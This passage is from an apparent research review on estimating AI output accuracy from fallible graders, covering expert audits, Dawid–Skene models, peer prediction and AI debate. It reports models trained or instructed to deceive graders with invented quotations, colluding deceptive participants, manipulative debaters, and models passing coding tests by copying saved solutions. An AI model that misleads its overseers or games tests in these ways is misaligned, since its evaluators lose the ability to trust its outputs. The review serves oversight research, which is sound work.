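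*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a better audit design for a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Experts decided the labels for all 107 tasks on which two rounds of language-model labels disagreed. Pairs of reviewers then independently checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds had agreed, and found 2 wrong labels. Both were in a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. Weighting by group size gives an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The paper does not treat this estimate as an upper limit, because groups where the reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

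Any small expert sample can miss rare errors. If the lower tiers make a certain kind of mistake on 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes this point about a language model that codes texts for social science and overlooks many cases of what it is looking for. A simple random sample contains almost none of the overlooked cases, so the paper recommends sampling more heavily from the groups where such errors matter most.

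Using AI to choose which outputs to check does not avoid the problem if the AI shares the error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a human annotator and two AI judges looked for wrong labels in collections of photographs. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they are hard for computer vision, the judges missed almost all the errors that the annotator found. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) presents a data set for guessing a speaker's attributes from text. Human relabelling concentrated on cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels, and the paper warns that this makes Claude's own score on the data set hard to interpret.

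Experts should also reach their verdicts without seeing those of the lower tiers. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators who saw a proposed label for an object in an image were more likely to choose that label than annotators who saw none, although the effect varied between data sets. Similarly, an expert who knows two graders have approved an output may read it less critically. The expert correction would then be too small, and most of the missed errors would be in outputs on which the lower tiers agree.

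### How often experts are wrong

Experts often agree with each other. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models choose what a given fictional character would do. Three outside experts answered 176 of its questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld every key, but this is weaker evidence because that expert knew the keyed answers. Agreement is a better measure of correctness on this task than on most, since what a character would probably do is close to a matter of informed opinion.

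Expert-written answer keys in science have done much worse. According to a summary in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the literature, found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers to HLE's chemistry and biology questions. The same page quotes disagreement rates among expert reviewers of 18% and 25% on a health-related subset, depending on the review method.

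These rates probably overstate the errors that experts would make in an audit. Contributors to HLE had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The rule therefore favoured faulty questions, much as choosing the most approved checkpoint favours a high false approval rate. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Writing a hard question with a single answer is also a different task from checking someone else's answer.

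The results still show that credentials alone do not make a top tier reliable. A previous round of corrections does not guarantee reliability either. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to direct an expert to suspicious questions, and the expert found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed. Evaluators can measure how consistent experts are by having two of them independently check some of the same outputs. This would reveal individual slips, but not mistakes that experts in the field tend to share.

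### Making a tier harder to mislead

An expert tier helps only if the experts make fewer errors than the auditors on the outputs that mislead the auditors. Experts who are more accurate on average but are fooled by the same invented quotation would not correct the auditors' error.

The simplest advantage an expert auditor can have is more time. An expert who reads a whole passage can notice that a quotation is not in it, or that a real quotation means something else in context. But more time helps only if the auditor uses it to look at new evidence. Cowen-Breen and colleagues stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning and asked it whether a mathematical solution contained an error. Its verdicts were more accurate after more reasoning, but its pass rate was not generally less biased. An automatic judge is only a rough guide to how people behave, but a human auditor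 could also spend extra time becoming more certain of a first impression.

The little direct evidence from 2025 on training auditors as a cheap substitute for experts is discouraging. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), seven computer science graduate students read a model's written reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its final answer would be safe. Those who first received 100 examples with the right answers did worse on the 60 test cases than those who received none. Interviews afterwards suggested that the trained students had learned to rely on superficial features, such as the length of the reasoning. One of them said it would have taken 20 hours to study the examples properly.

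Seven people are too few to show that training does harm, and the task was to predict an answer rather than to grade one. The study is more useful as a warning about how to train auditors. Examples teach people the signs that accompanied past errors, and a system optimised for approval may produce errors without those signs. Teaching auditors a procedure, such as solving the problem before looking at the answer, may work better on such a system. That procedure greatly helped Zhou's automatic judge, but Chan and colleagues did not test this kind of training.

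#### Planted errors

An evaluator can test any tier by inserting known mistakes into otherwise good outputs and counting how many of the altered outputs the graders approve. This shows whether graders are paying attention, whether they get worse as the day goes on, and whether experts catch more mistakes than ordinary auditors. The altered outputs must look like normal work, or graders will learn to recognise the test.

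The miss rate on planted errors can differ greatly from the false approval rate f on the system's own errors. Suppose the auditors in the running example miss 10% of planted errors but 30% of the system's real ones. An evaluator who trusted the 10% figure and knew that the auditors reject 5% of correct outputs would get (69 − 10)/85, or 69%, from the Rogan–Gladen correction, so the test would seem to confirm the inflated figure. The probe that caught planted flaws but failed on Wen and colleagues' trained model may be a similar case.

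A person who plants an error usually changes one thing in a good output, whereas training against a judge can change every feature of an output that would have given an error away, including its structure and style. The best planted errors are therefore real wrong outputs that have already got past auditors, preferably from the latest version of the system. Even these include only errors that someone eventually caught. If planted errors are easier to spot than the system's own, the miss rate on them is best treated as a lower limit on f. A high rate is then enough to disqualify a tier, but a tier with a low rate may still miss many of the system's own errors.

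#### Running the code

Running a program provides evidence that persuasive writing cannot change. Running more thorough tests would have exposed many of the wrong programs that graders approved after a few easy tests of their own. But somebody has to write those tests, and the resulting labels are only as reliable as the tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, were broken. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark that had itself been revised to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training.

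The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required class names from the original solution that the task description did not mention. The two audits' figures may differ because "broken" covers more than "unsolvable", but deciding which tasks fit either category still takes human judgment.

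Tests that are too strict reject correct programs and make a system look worse than it is. Tests can also pass work that they should not. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from a project's saved history instead of solving the task. The copied code ran correctly, so the test result was accurate, but it didn't show the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. A top tier for code therefore needs people who read the program and its history as well as the test results, and write new tests after seeing the program.

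#### Later outcomes

Later events can also show whether an output was correct. A bug may appear in use, or a patient's illness may take the course that a diagnosis predicted. The FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard, its term for the best available method for determining whether a patient has a condition. Outcomes are hard to fake with a persuasive explanation because they depend on what the output did.

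Outcomes arrive late, though, and a developer who waits six months to see which programs fail may have replaced the system twice by then. Many outcomes also have several causes, so a patient may have recovered because of good advice or by luck. The most serious problem is selection. People usually act only on outputs that somebody has approved, so evaluators can learn about wrong approvals from outcomes, but rarely about wrong rejections. The outputs with outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because the verdict determines which labels are missing. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a random sample of outputs, regardless of the verdicts, in a setting where failures do no harm. Even then, an error that nobody notices in use would count as a success.

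#### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts a proof that a program meets its specification, the program does so on every input the specification covers, unless the checker itself is faulty. The false approval rate on the single question of whether the program meets its specification is practically zero, and it doesn't depend on how fluent the author is or how tired the reader is.

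The checker cannot determine whether the specification captures what people want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a valid proof can show that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to see, but omissions are harder to spot in the specification of an operating system or a bank's payment software, which can run to thousands of lines. Training a system to get its proofs accepted can reward it for finding those omissions.

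Proof still makes the human task easier when one specification serves for thousands of outputs, because experts can spend weeks examining it instead of minutes on each program. That advantage disappears if the system writes its own specifications, since the auditors must then judge each one. Much of what evaluators want to know, such as whether medical advice is sound or a summary is fair, has no formal specification. A developer who uses proofs as the top tier can therefore draw conclusions only about the kinds of output for which someone can fully and correctly specify a right answer.

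## Estimating without any fully trusted label

For many outputs, evaluators have no proof, test or expert verdict they can fully trust. They can still learn something by treating every grader as fallible. One approach infers graders' error rates from how often they agree with each other. Another sets limits on the error rates and works out which accuracies are consistent with those limits.

### Voting

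A majority vote can reduce independent errors but not shared ones, and it helps less as graders become easier to mislead. If each of three graders approves a share f of wrong outputs, and their errors are independent, the majority approves a share f³ + 3f²(1 − f) of the wrong outputs.

| Each grader's false approval rate | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of nine, independent errors | Any majority, fully shared errors |
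|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% | 30% |
| 48% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 48% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 60% |

Wen and colleagues' graders approved 30% of wrong programs before the model's training and 48% afterwards. A majority vote of three independent graders with those rates would have approved 21.6% before and 47.0% afterwards, so the training would have removed almost all the benefit of voting. When each grader's error rate is above 50%, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single grader, and adding graders increases the error further. In the reading task, the graders' error rates after training were above 50%, at 65% and 70%.

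### How three graders can reveal their error rates

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. In the Dawid–Skene model, each grader has their own false approval and false rejection rates. The model assumes that errors are independent given the truth, so among wrong outputs, for example, one grader's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under this assumption, graders agree more often than chance only because their grades all depend on the truth, so how often they agree shows how accurate they are.

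Three graders are enough to estimate accuracy without a fully trusted label. Their verdicts on an output can form eight patterns, and because the pattern frequencies add up to 100%, they give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the accuracy θ and each grader's two error rates. Two graders would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

To solve for θ, count each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, and let q be a grader's Youden's index, 1 − m − f. Under the independence assumption, the covariance between the first two graders' verdicts is θ(1 − θ)q₁q₂, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. If the evaluator multiplies together all three graders' deviations from their own averages, the mean product is θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)q₁q₂q₃. Squaring that mean and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every q and leaves

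(1 − 2θ)² / ( θ(1 − θ) )

Suppose three auditors with the running example's error rates, f = 30% and m = 5%, grade outputs of which 60% are correct. Each covariance is 0.1014, the mean triple product is −0.0132, and the ratio is 0.167. Accuracies of 60% and 40% both give that ratio. The evaluator can rule out 40% by assuming that at least one auditor approves correct outputs more often than wrong ones, since every auditor does the opposite in that solution. The covariances then give each auditor's q, and the approval rates give f and m.

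### Allowing for known causes of shared error

Long or difficult outputs can cause several graders to make the same mistake, which breaks the independence assumption. In August 2026 Egami and Shin proposed a weaker assumption, which requires errors to be independent only among outputs with the same true label and observed features. The features can include length, writing style, the prompt version, a grader's recorded fatigue or an embedding (a numerical summary of a text). Error rates can then vary between outputs.

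Their method estimates each grader's error rates for outputs with given features, then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to every single verdict:

a = (verdict − f) / (1 − m − f)

The corrected verdict a averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. For three graders, the method combines the corrected verdicts as

a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ − 2a₁a₂a₃

This also averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, and it still does if the estimated error rates for one of the three graders are inaccurate.

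Egami and Shin first tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, estimating how tone differs between Facebook and television. When they treated the majority vote of the three best labels as the truth, their 95% intervals contained the correct value 1.8% of the time. Voting with fifteen labels raised this to only 53.8%, while the new method's intervals contained the correct value 94.8% of the time. The simulation made the labels' errors independent, so these results support the method's mathematics but don't test whether errors in real labels are independent.

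A second test used real labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 on 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how an accusation of wrongdoing against local officials related to whether a complaint was reported to their superiors. With expert labels, the coefficient was −1.04. Using a single model's labels gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39, while the new method gave −0.84 without expert labels. Over 500 resamples, the new method's intervals contained the expert-label coefficient 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a method related to PPI that used 500 expert labels.

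Coverage of 86% is impressive for a method with no trusted labels, but it is below the nominal 95%. Two of the three models came from the same family, which Egami and Shin warn makes shared errors more likely. The complaints were also ordinary texts that nobody had optimised to mislead the graders.

With only three graders, an evaluator cannot test the independence assumption from the verdicts alone, because the model has as many unknowns as there are independent frequencies. Four graders give 15 independent frequencies for 9 unknowns, which leaves six checks. The evaluator can also repeat the analysis with different sets of three graders and compare the answers. Egami and Shin caution that passing these tests does not establish independence. If the assumption is in serious doubt, they recommend collecting some trusted labels, so the evaluator again faces the problem of obtaining them.

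### Persuasive errors as a common cause

A persuasive wrong output can mislead several graders for the same reason. The following table shows how this affects the Dawid–Skene estimate. In all three cases, 60% of outputs are correct, and each grader approves 30% of the wrong outputs and rejects 5% of the correct ones. In the second case, half of the wrong outputs are polished, and each grader independently approves 60% of the polished wrong outputs and none of the other wrong ones. In the third, about 32% of the wrong outputs look exactly like correct ones, and graders reject all the other wrong ones.

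| | Independent errors | Polished errors | Indistinguishable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 52.5% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| Two approve | 15.7% | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| One approves | 18.1% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| None approves | 13.7% | 21.3% | 27.4% |
| Single grader's approval rate | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Dawid–Skene estimate of accuracy | 60% | 74% | 73% |

When the graders share errors, the estimate is further from the truth than a single grader's approval rate. The model counts all agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates how accurate the graders are. In the third case, it estimates their false approval rate as zero.

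Egami and Shin's method can correct the estimate in the second case if the evaluator records which outputs are polished. Among polished outputs the graders' errors are independent, so the method can recover the 60% false approval rate from their verdicts, and the estimate returns to 60%. An embedding might capture polish without anyone defining it. The method estimates error rates from the current outputs, so it does not depend on measurements that training may have made obsolete.

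In the third case, recording persuasiveness does not help. Graders approve 95% of the outputs that look correct, whether or not they are, so their verdicts on those outputs contain no information about which ones are correct. Egami and Shin's method requires every grader to distinguish correct from wrong outputs at every value of the features. If the evaluator had not recorded persuasiveness, the diagnostic tests would not reveal the problem, because the graders' verdicts are independent given whether an output looks correct. The model fits perfectly with any number of graders, and every set of three gives the same wrong answer.

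Real cases probably fall between the second and the third. Egami and Shin suggest measuring an output's difficulty by how much additional models disagree about it, but a persuasive mistake may produce as little disagreement as an easy correct answer. Using an automatic judge and human auditors as separate graders doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In the running example, both approve 11 of every 40 wrong outputs, but they would both approve only about 7 if their errors were independent.

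Automatic judges are far from independent even on material that nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate, each of which 100 people had answered. He calculated the effective number of votes as

k / ( 1 + (k − 1)r )

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main data set r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%.

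Question difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, and even with ten levels of difficulty, 66% to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained. The Dawid–Skene model and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of it. Richer features might do better, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

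Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But he treated the majority verdict of the 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. The comparison therefore provides little reassurance about outputs that mislead most auditors.

### Rewarding informative agreement

Peer prediction also does without trusted labels, but it is mainly a way to encourage honest reports. Researchers developed it for settings such as crowdsourcing, where a payer cannot check the answers. Paying people whenever they agree would not work, since they could all approve everything. Peer prediction instead rewards a report for making another person's report easier to predict than it was before. One common score is

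log P(other's report, given yours) − log P(other's report)

Suppose two auditors have the running example's error rates and make independent errors. With natural logarithms, an honest auditor earns an average of 0.11 per output. If one auditor approves everything while the scorer assumes honest work, the average falls to −0.07, even though the two auditors agree 69% of the time.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is with and without seeing another's. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant can gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. A second theorem extends this result, approximately, to large, varied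 groups whose beliefs differ.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ordinary language-model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Most of the deceptive models were instructed to deceive, but Qiu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the misleading reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what the other participants wrote, which widens the score gap between helpful and misleading answers.

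The guarantee covers a participant who deceives alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Copies of one model, or successive versions of it, could easily share a deceptive strategy, so an evaluator cannot assume that deceivers will be a minority.

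Robertson and Koyejo ask a model whether two responses come from the same source document, rather than which is better. Their score is the share of true pairs the model recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. An agent that distorts what it knows about the source can only reduce the information its response shares with honest ones, so distortion should not raise its expected score. They tested this by altering the responses with odd capitalisation, inserted tags, padding and repeated patterns. Their measure scored 0.71 to 0.76 at separating faithful from problematic responses, where 0.5 is chance, while the judges mentioned earlier scored no higher than 0.67.

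None of these alterations involved an agent deliberately adding details from the source to increase the overlap. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that such an agent could raise its score while making its answer less useful, and that their method measures information shared with peers, not correctness. The model trained by Wen and colleagues supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, and such an answer could easily be judged to come from the same source as an honest one.

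When graders share errors, peer prediction can penalise accuracy. With the indistinguishable errors in the table above, an ordinary auditor would earn 0.37 per output if the scorer knew how each auditor's verdicts relate to the others'. An infallible auditor, who rejects the convincing mistakes, would earn 0.26, because those rejections make the other auditors' verdicts harder to predict. The infallible auditor could earn more by approving whatever looked right.

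### Reporting a range

An evaluator who cannot justify any assumption about how graders' errors are related can report a range of possible accuracies. With h for the approval rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the accuracy for any assumed f and m:

θ = (h − f) / (1 − m − f)

For a fixed h between f and 1 − m, a higher f implies lower accuracy and a higher m implies higher accuracy. If the evaluator can justify only the bounds f ≤ 50% and m ≤ 10%, an approval rate of 69% puts accuracy between (69 − 50)/50 = 38%, when f = 50% and m = 0, and 69/90 = 77%, when f = 0 and m = 10%.

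Sampling error widens this range. The audit in the running example puts the approval rate between about 65% and 73%, so the range for the true accuracy becomes 30% to 81%. A larger audit would bring it back towards 38% to 77%, but only tighter limits on f and m can narrow it further. The 30% to 81% range is much wider than the PPI interval of 65% to 73%, but it contains the true accuracy of 60%.

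Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, an approval rate of 69% is compatible with any accuracy. The outputs could all be wrong, with auditors mistakenly approving 69% of them, or all be correct, with auditors mistakenly rejecting 31%. Assuming that auditors approve correct outputs at least as often as wrong ones does not narrow the range, because the two approval rates could be equal. A method that assumes nothing about the errors and always reports an interval can keep its 95% coverage guarantee only if it reports the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

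Their main results concern panels of language models whose errors may be related in any way. Each model with known limits on its error rates gives a range for the true share, which must lie within all the ranges. In one example, three models labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts had found 65% to be toxic. The range was 35% to 73% when calculated only from the number of models that called each response toxic. Keeping track of which model gave which label narrowed it to 50% to 71%, or 47% to 74% after allowing for uncertainty in the measured error rates. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, set both ends of the range, so the other two models did not narrow it.

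If two graders' ranges do not overlap, at least one of the assumed limits must be wrong. Overlapping ranges are weaker evidence that the limits are right, because outputs optimised for approval could raise every grader's f at once.

### Breaking points

A range can be too wide to be useful even when a particular conclusion is secure. The evaluator can instead ask how high f would have to be to overturn the conclusion. That value is the conclusion's breaking point. For the claim that accuracy is above some level t, it is

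( h − t(1 − m) ) / (1 − t)

With h = 69% and m = 5%, the claim that more than half of the outputs are correct holds as long as f is below 43%. The table gives the values of f at which other claims stop holding, and its last column uses the lower end of the audit's interval.

| Claim about accuracy | Breaking point, approval rate 69% | Breaking point, approval rate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | 52% | 45% |
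| Above 50% | 43% | 35% |
| Above 55% | 37% | 28% |
| Above 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Above 65% | 21% | 9% |

Readers who disagree about how easily the auditors can be misled can use their own estimate of f. The value of m also needs to be justified, because the breaking point for "more than half" falls from 43% to 38% if auditors never reject correct outputs.

The same calculation works for comparisons. In the earlier pair of versions, the approval rates are 69% and 76.2%, m is 5% for both, and f is 30% for the first. With these values, the second version is more accurate as long as its f is below 48%.

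### Where limits on false approval could come from

The most direct source is a set of wrong outputs whose status the evaluator knows and the auditors do not. If auditors approve 30 of 100 such outputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that f is below about 38%. This is below the 43% breaking point for "more than half", but above the 35% that allows for sampling error in the audit. With 300 wrong outputs and the same 30% approval, the limit falls to just below 35%. Chen and colleagues recommend using such confidence limits instead of the measured rates, and calculating them from data separate from the main sample.

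The known wrong outputs should come from the latest version of the system, because planted errors and older outputs may be easier to catch and so give only a lower limit on f. The evaluator also has to find wrong outputs without relying on the auditors, for example with tests or questions with known answers. If such answers exist only for easy tasks, applying the limit to harder tasks requires a further assumption.

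Published error rates are a weaker guide because they vary so much with the task and the system. In Chen and colleagues' data, three human annotators missed between 14% and 21% of the toxic responses. The false approval rates in Wen and colleagues' study ranged from about 30% to 70%.

The 50% limit on f used above can be too low, because a persuasive system can lead auditors to approve well over half of its wrong outputs. If f could be as high as 65%, an approval rate of 69% would guarantee only that accuracy is at least 11%. If f could reach 69%, the same approval rate would be possible even if every output were wrong.

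## Debate and AI assistance as a source of labels

Limits on the false approval rate f would matter less if auditors had help that reduced their mistakes. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let weaker judges assess the work of stronger systems, often with help from AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is that people can verify only what their expertise allows. An AI assistant that points out errors could ease that bottleneck, but it could also persuade auditors to approve more errors.

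### How a debate produces an audit label

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. To use it in an audit, the evaluator takes one output from the random sample, such as an answer to a legal question. One AI debater argues that the answer is right, and another argues for the best alternative. After a fixed number of rounds, a person reads the transcript and picks a winner. Picking the first debater approves the output, and picking the second rejects it. This verdict can serve as the audit label in PPI or as a higher-tier label in a chain of corrections.

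In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate and make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. An ordinary audit is close to open consultancy if the auditor reads a system's answer and its explanation. Other kinds of AI assistance are less structured. For example, an assistant might list claims worth checking or write a short case for each answer.

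Debate might help because each side gains by exposing the other's errors. Finding a mistake in a long document can take an hour, but checking one that someone has pointed out may take a minute. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, a grader accepted a wrong answer because of an invented quotation. An opponent who knew the passage could have said that the quotation was missing, and the grader could have searched the text to check. The wrong answer would then no longer have looked correct. Statistical methods cannot achieve this because they only reanalyse verdicts that auditors have already given.

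The argument assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which is not always true. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions earlier human trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. The researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to counter the ambiguity, but AISI notes that more recent human experiments have not used it.

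In every protocol, the label is a person's verdict after hearing AI arguments, so the PPI interval is valid for the share of outputs that similar judges would approve after similar debates. Better debaters or a longer word limit would change that share even if the evaluated system stayed the same. Only experiments on questions with known answers can show whether that share is closer to the truth than the share judges would approve without AI arguments.

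### Debate and false beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debate experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words. Participants chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence, both before and after the debate.

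The researchers also asked each participant a more general question about the topic. For instance, people who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft are less likely to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half of the participants held the false general belief.

| Protocol and general belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
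|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate led 19 judges to switch to the right answer and 4 to switch away from it, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy led 16 to switch to the right answer and 18 to switch away from it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did (58 to 68).

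The advantage over consultancy is less certain than it appears from these figures. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points with a margin of error of about 15. With 92 judges, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than a coin toss. Judges who started with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Although the experiment is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, it is weak evidence that debate makes them reliable.

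Judges who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. In a pooled sample, 61% of judges were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. But an evaluator who kept only the confident verdicts would no longer have a random sample.

The same debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other proprietary models changed little. Accuracy fell in all three small open-weight models, most sharply in Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data.

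Most of the AI judges were also far more accurate without a debate than the human judges were after one. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right statement 93% of the time before any debate. If each grader errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, Gemini would approve about 59% of the outputs of a system that is 60% accurate, while people who had read a debate would approve about 52%. PPI would then replace a nearly correct estimate with a worse one, as with the infallible judge described earlier.

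*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse, with human judges beating AI judges under every protocol. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see. No judge could know the answer in advance, so they all depended on the debaters for evidence.

Debate helps less when the judge can already see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier work found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic than in tests with a hidden passage. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Many audits fall between a hidden passage and a fully visible problem. Wen and colleagues' graders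 had the passage on screen but no time to read it all, so a debater who pointed to the right paragraph could have saved them most of the work. Pointing to the right part would help less with a short proof that the auditor has read in full but does not understand.

### Debaters who manipulate the judge

One debater in each of those debates had to defend a false statement, but nobody told it to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave such instructions in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges had not read the story. They learned the facts from the debaters, who could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

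The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: adding length, adding technical jargon, adding a logical fallacy, or moving information to anchor the judge's opinion early. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

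Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that they differed.

In an audit, the debater defending the system's output could use these techniques whether the output was right or wrong. If they worked equally well in both cases, f would rise and the false rejection rate m would fall, each by about 9 points. The system would then gain 8.6 points of approval over an equally accurate system with a plainer defender, and PPI would not remove this spurious advantage.

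The experiment may overstate how well manipulation works in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the rebuttal answered the original argument. A live opponent could have pointed out the false dilemma or the empty jargon. The study shows how people react to manipulation that nobody challenges, but the case for debate depends on the opponent challenging it. On the other hand, a dishonest system might lie about the evidence and adapt its arguments to a particular judge, neither of which the debaters could do.

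Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. This 22-point difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each one. The two figures average 52%, so judges did little better than guessing after these debates.

Only 30% of the participants who saw a manipulated debate could identify which side had used the technique. Those participants sided with the manipulative side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't identify it. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but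 evaluators could easily test whether it helps to ask judges which piece of evidence decided their verdict.

### Advisers who are usually right

Auditors generally know that the system they are checking performs well, which may make them too willing to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

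In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a model. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the model's direct answer. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no significant overall benefit. An exploratory analysis did show a benefit on the questions that the model had got wrong, where an auditor needs help most.

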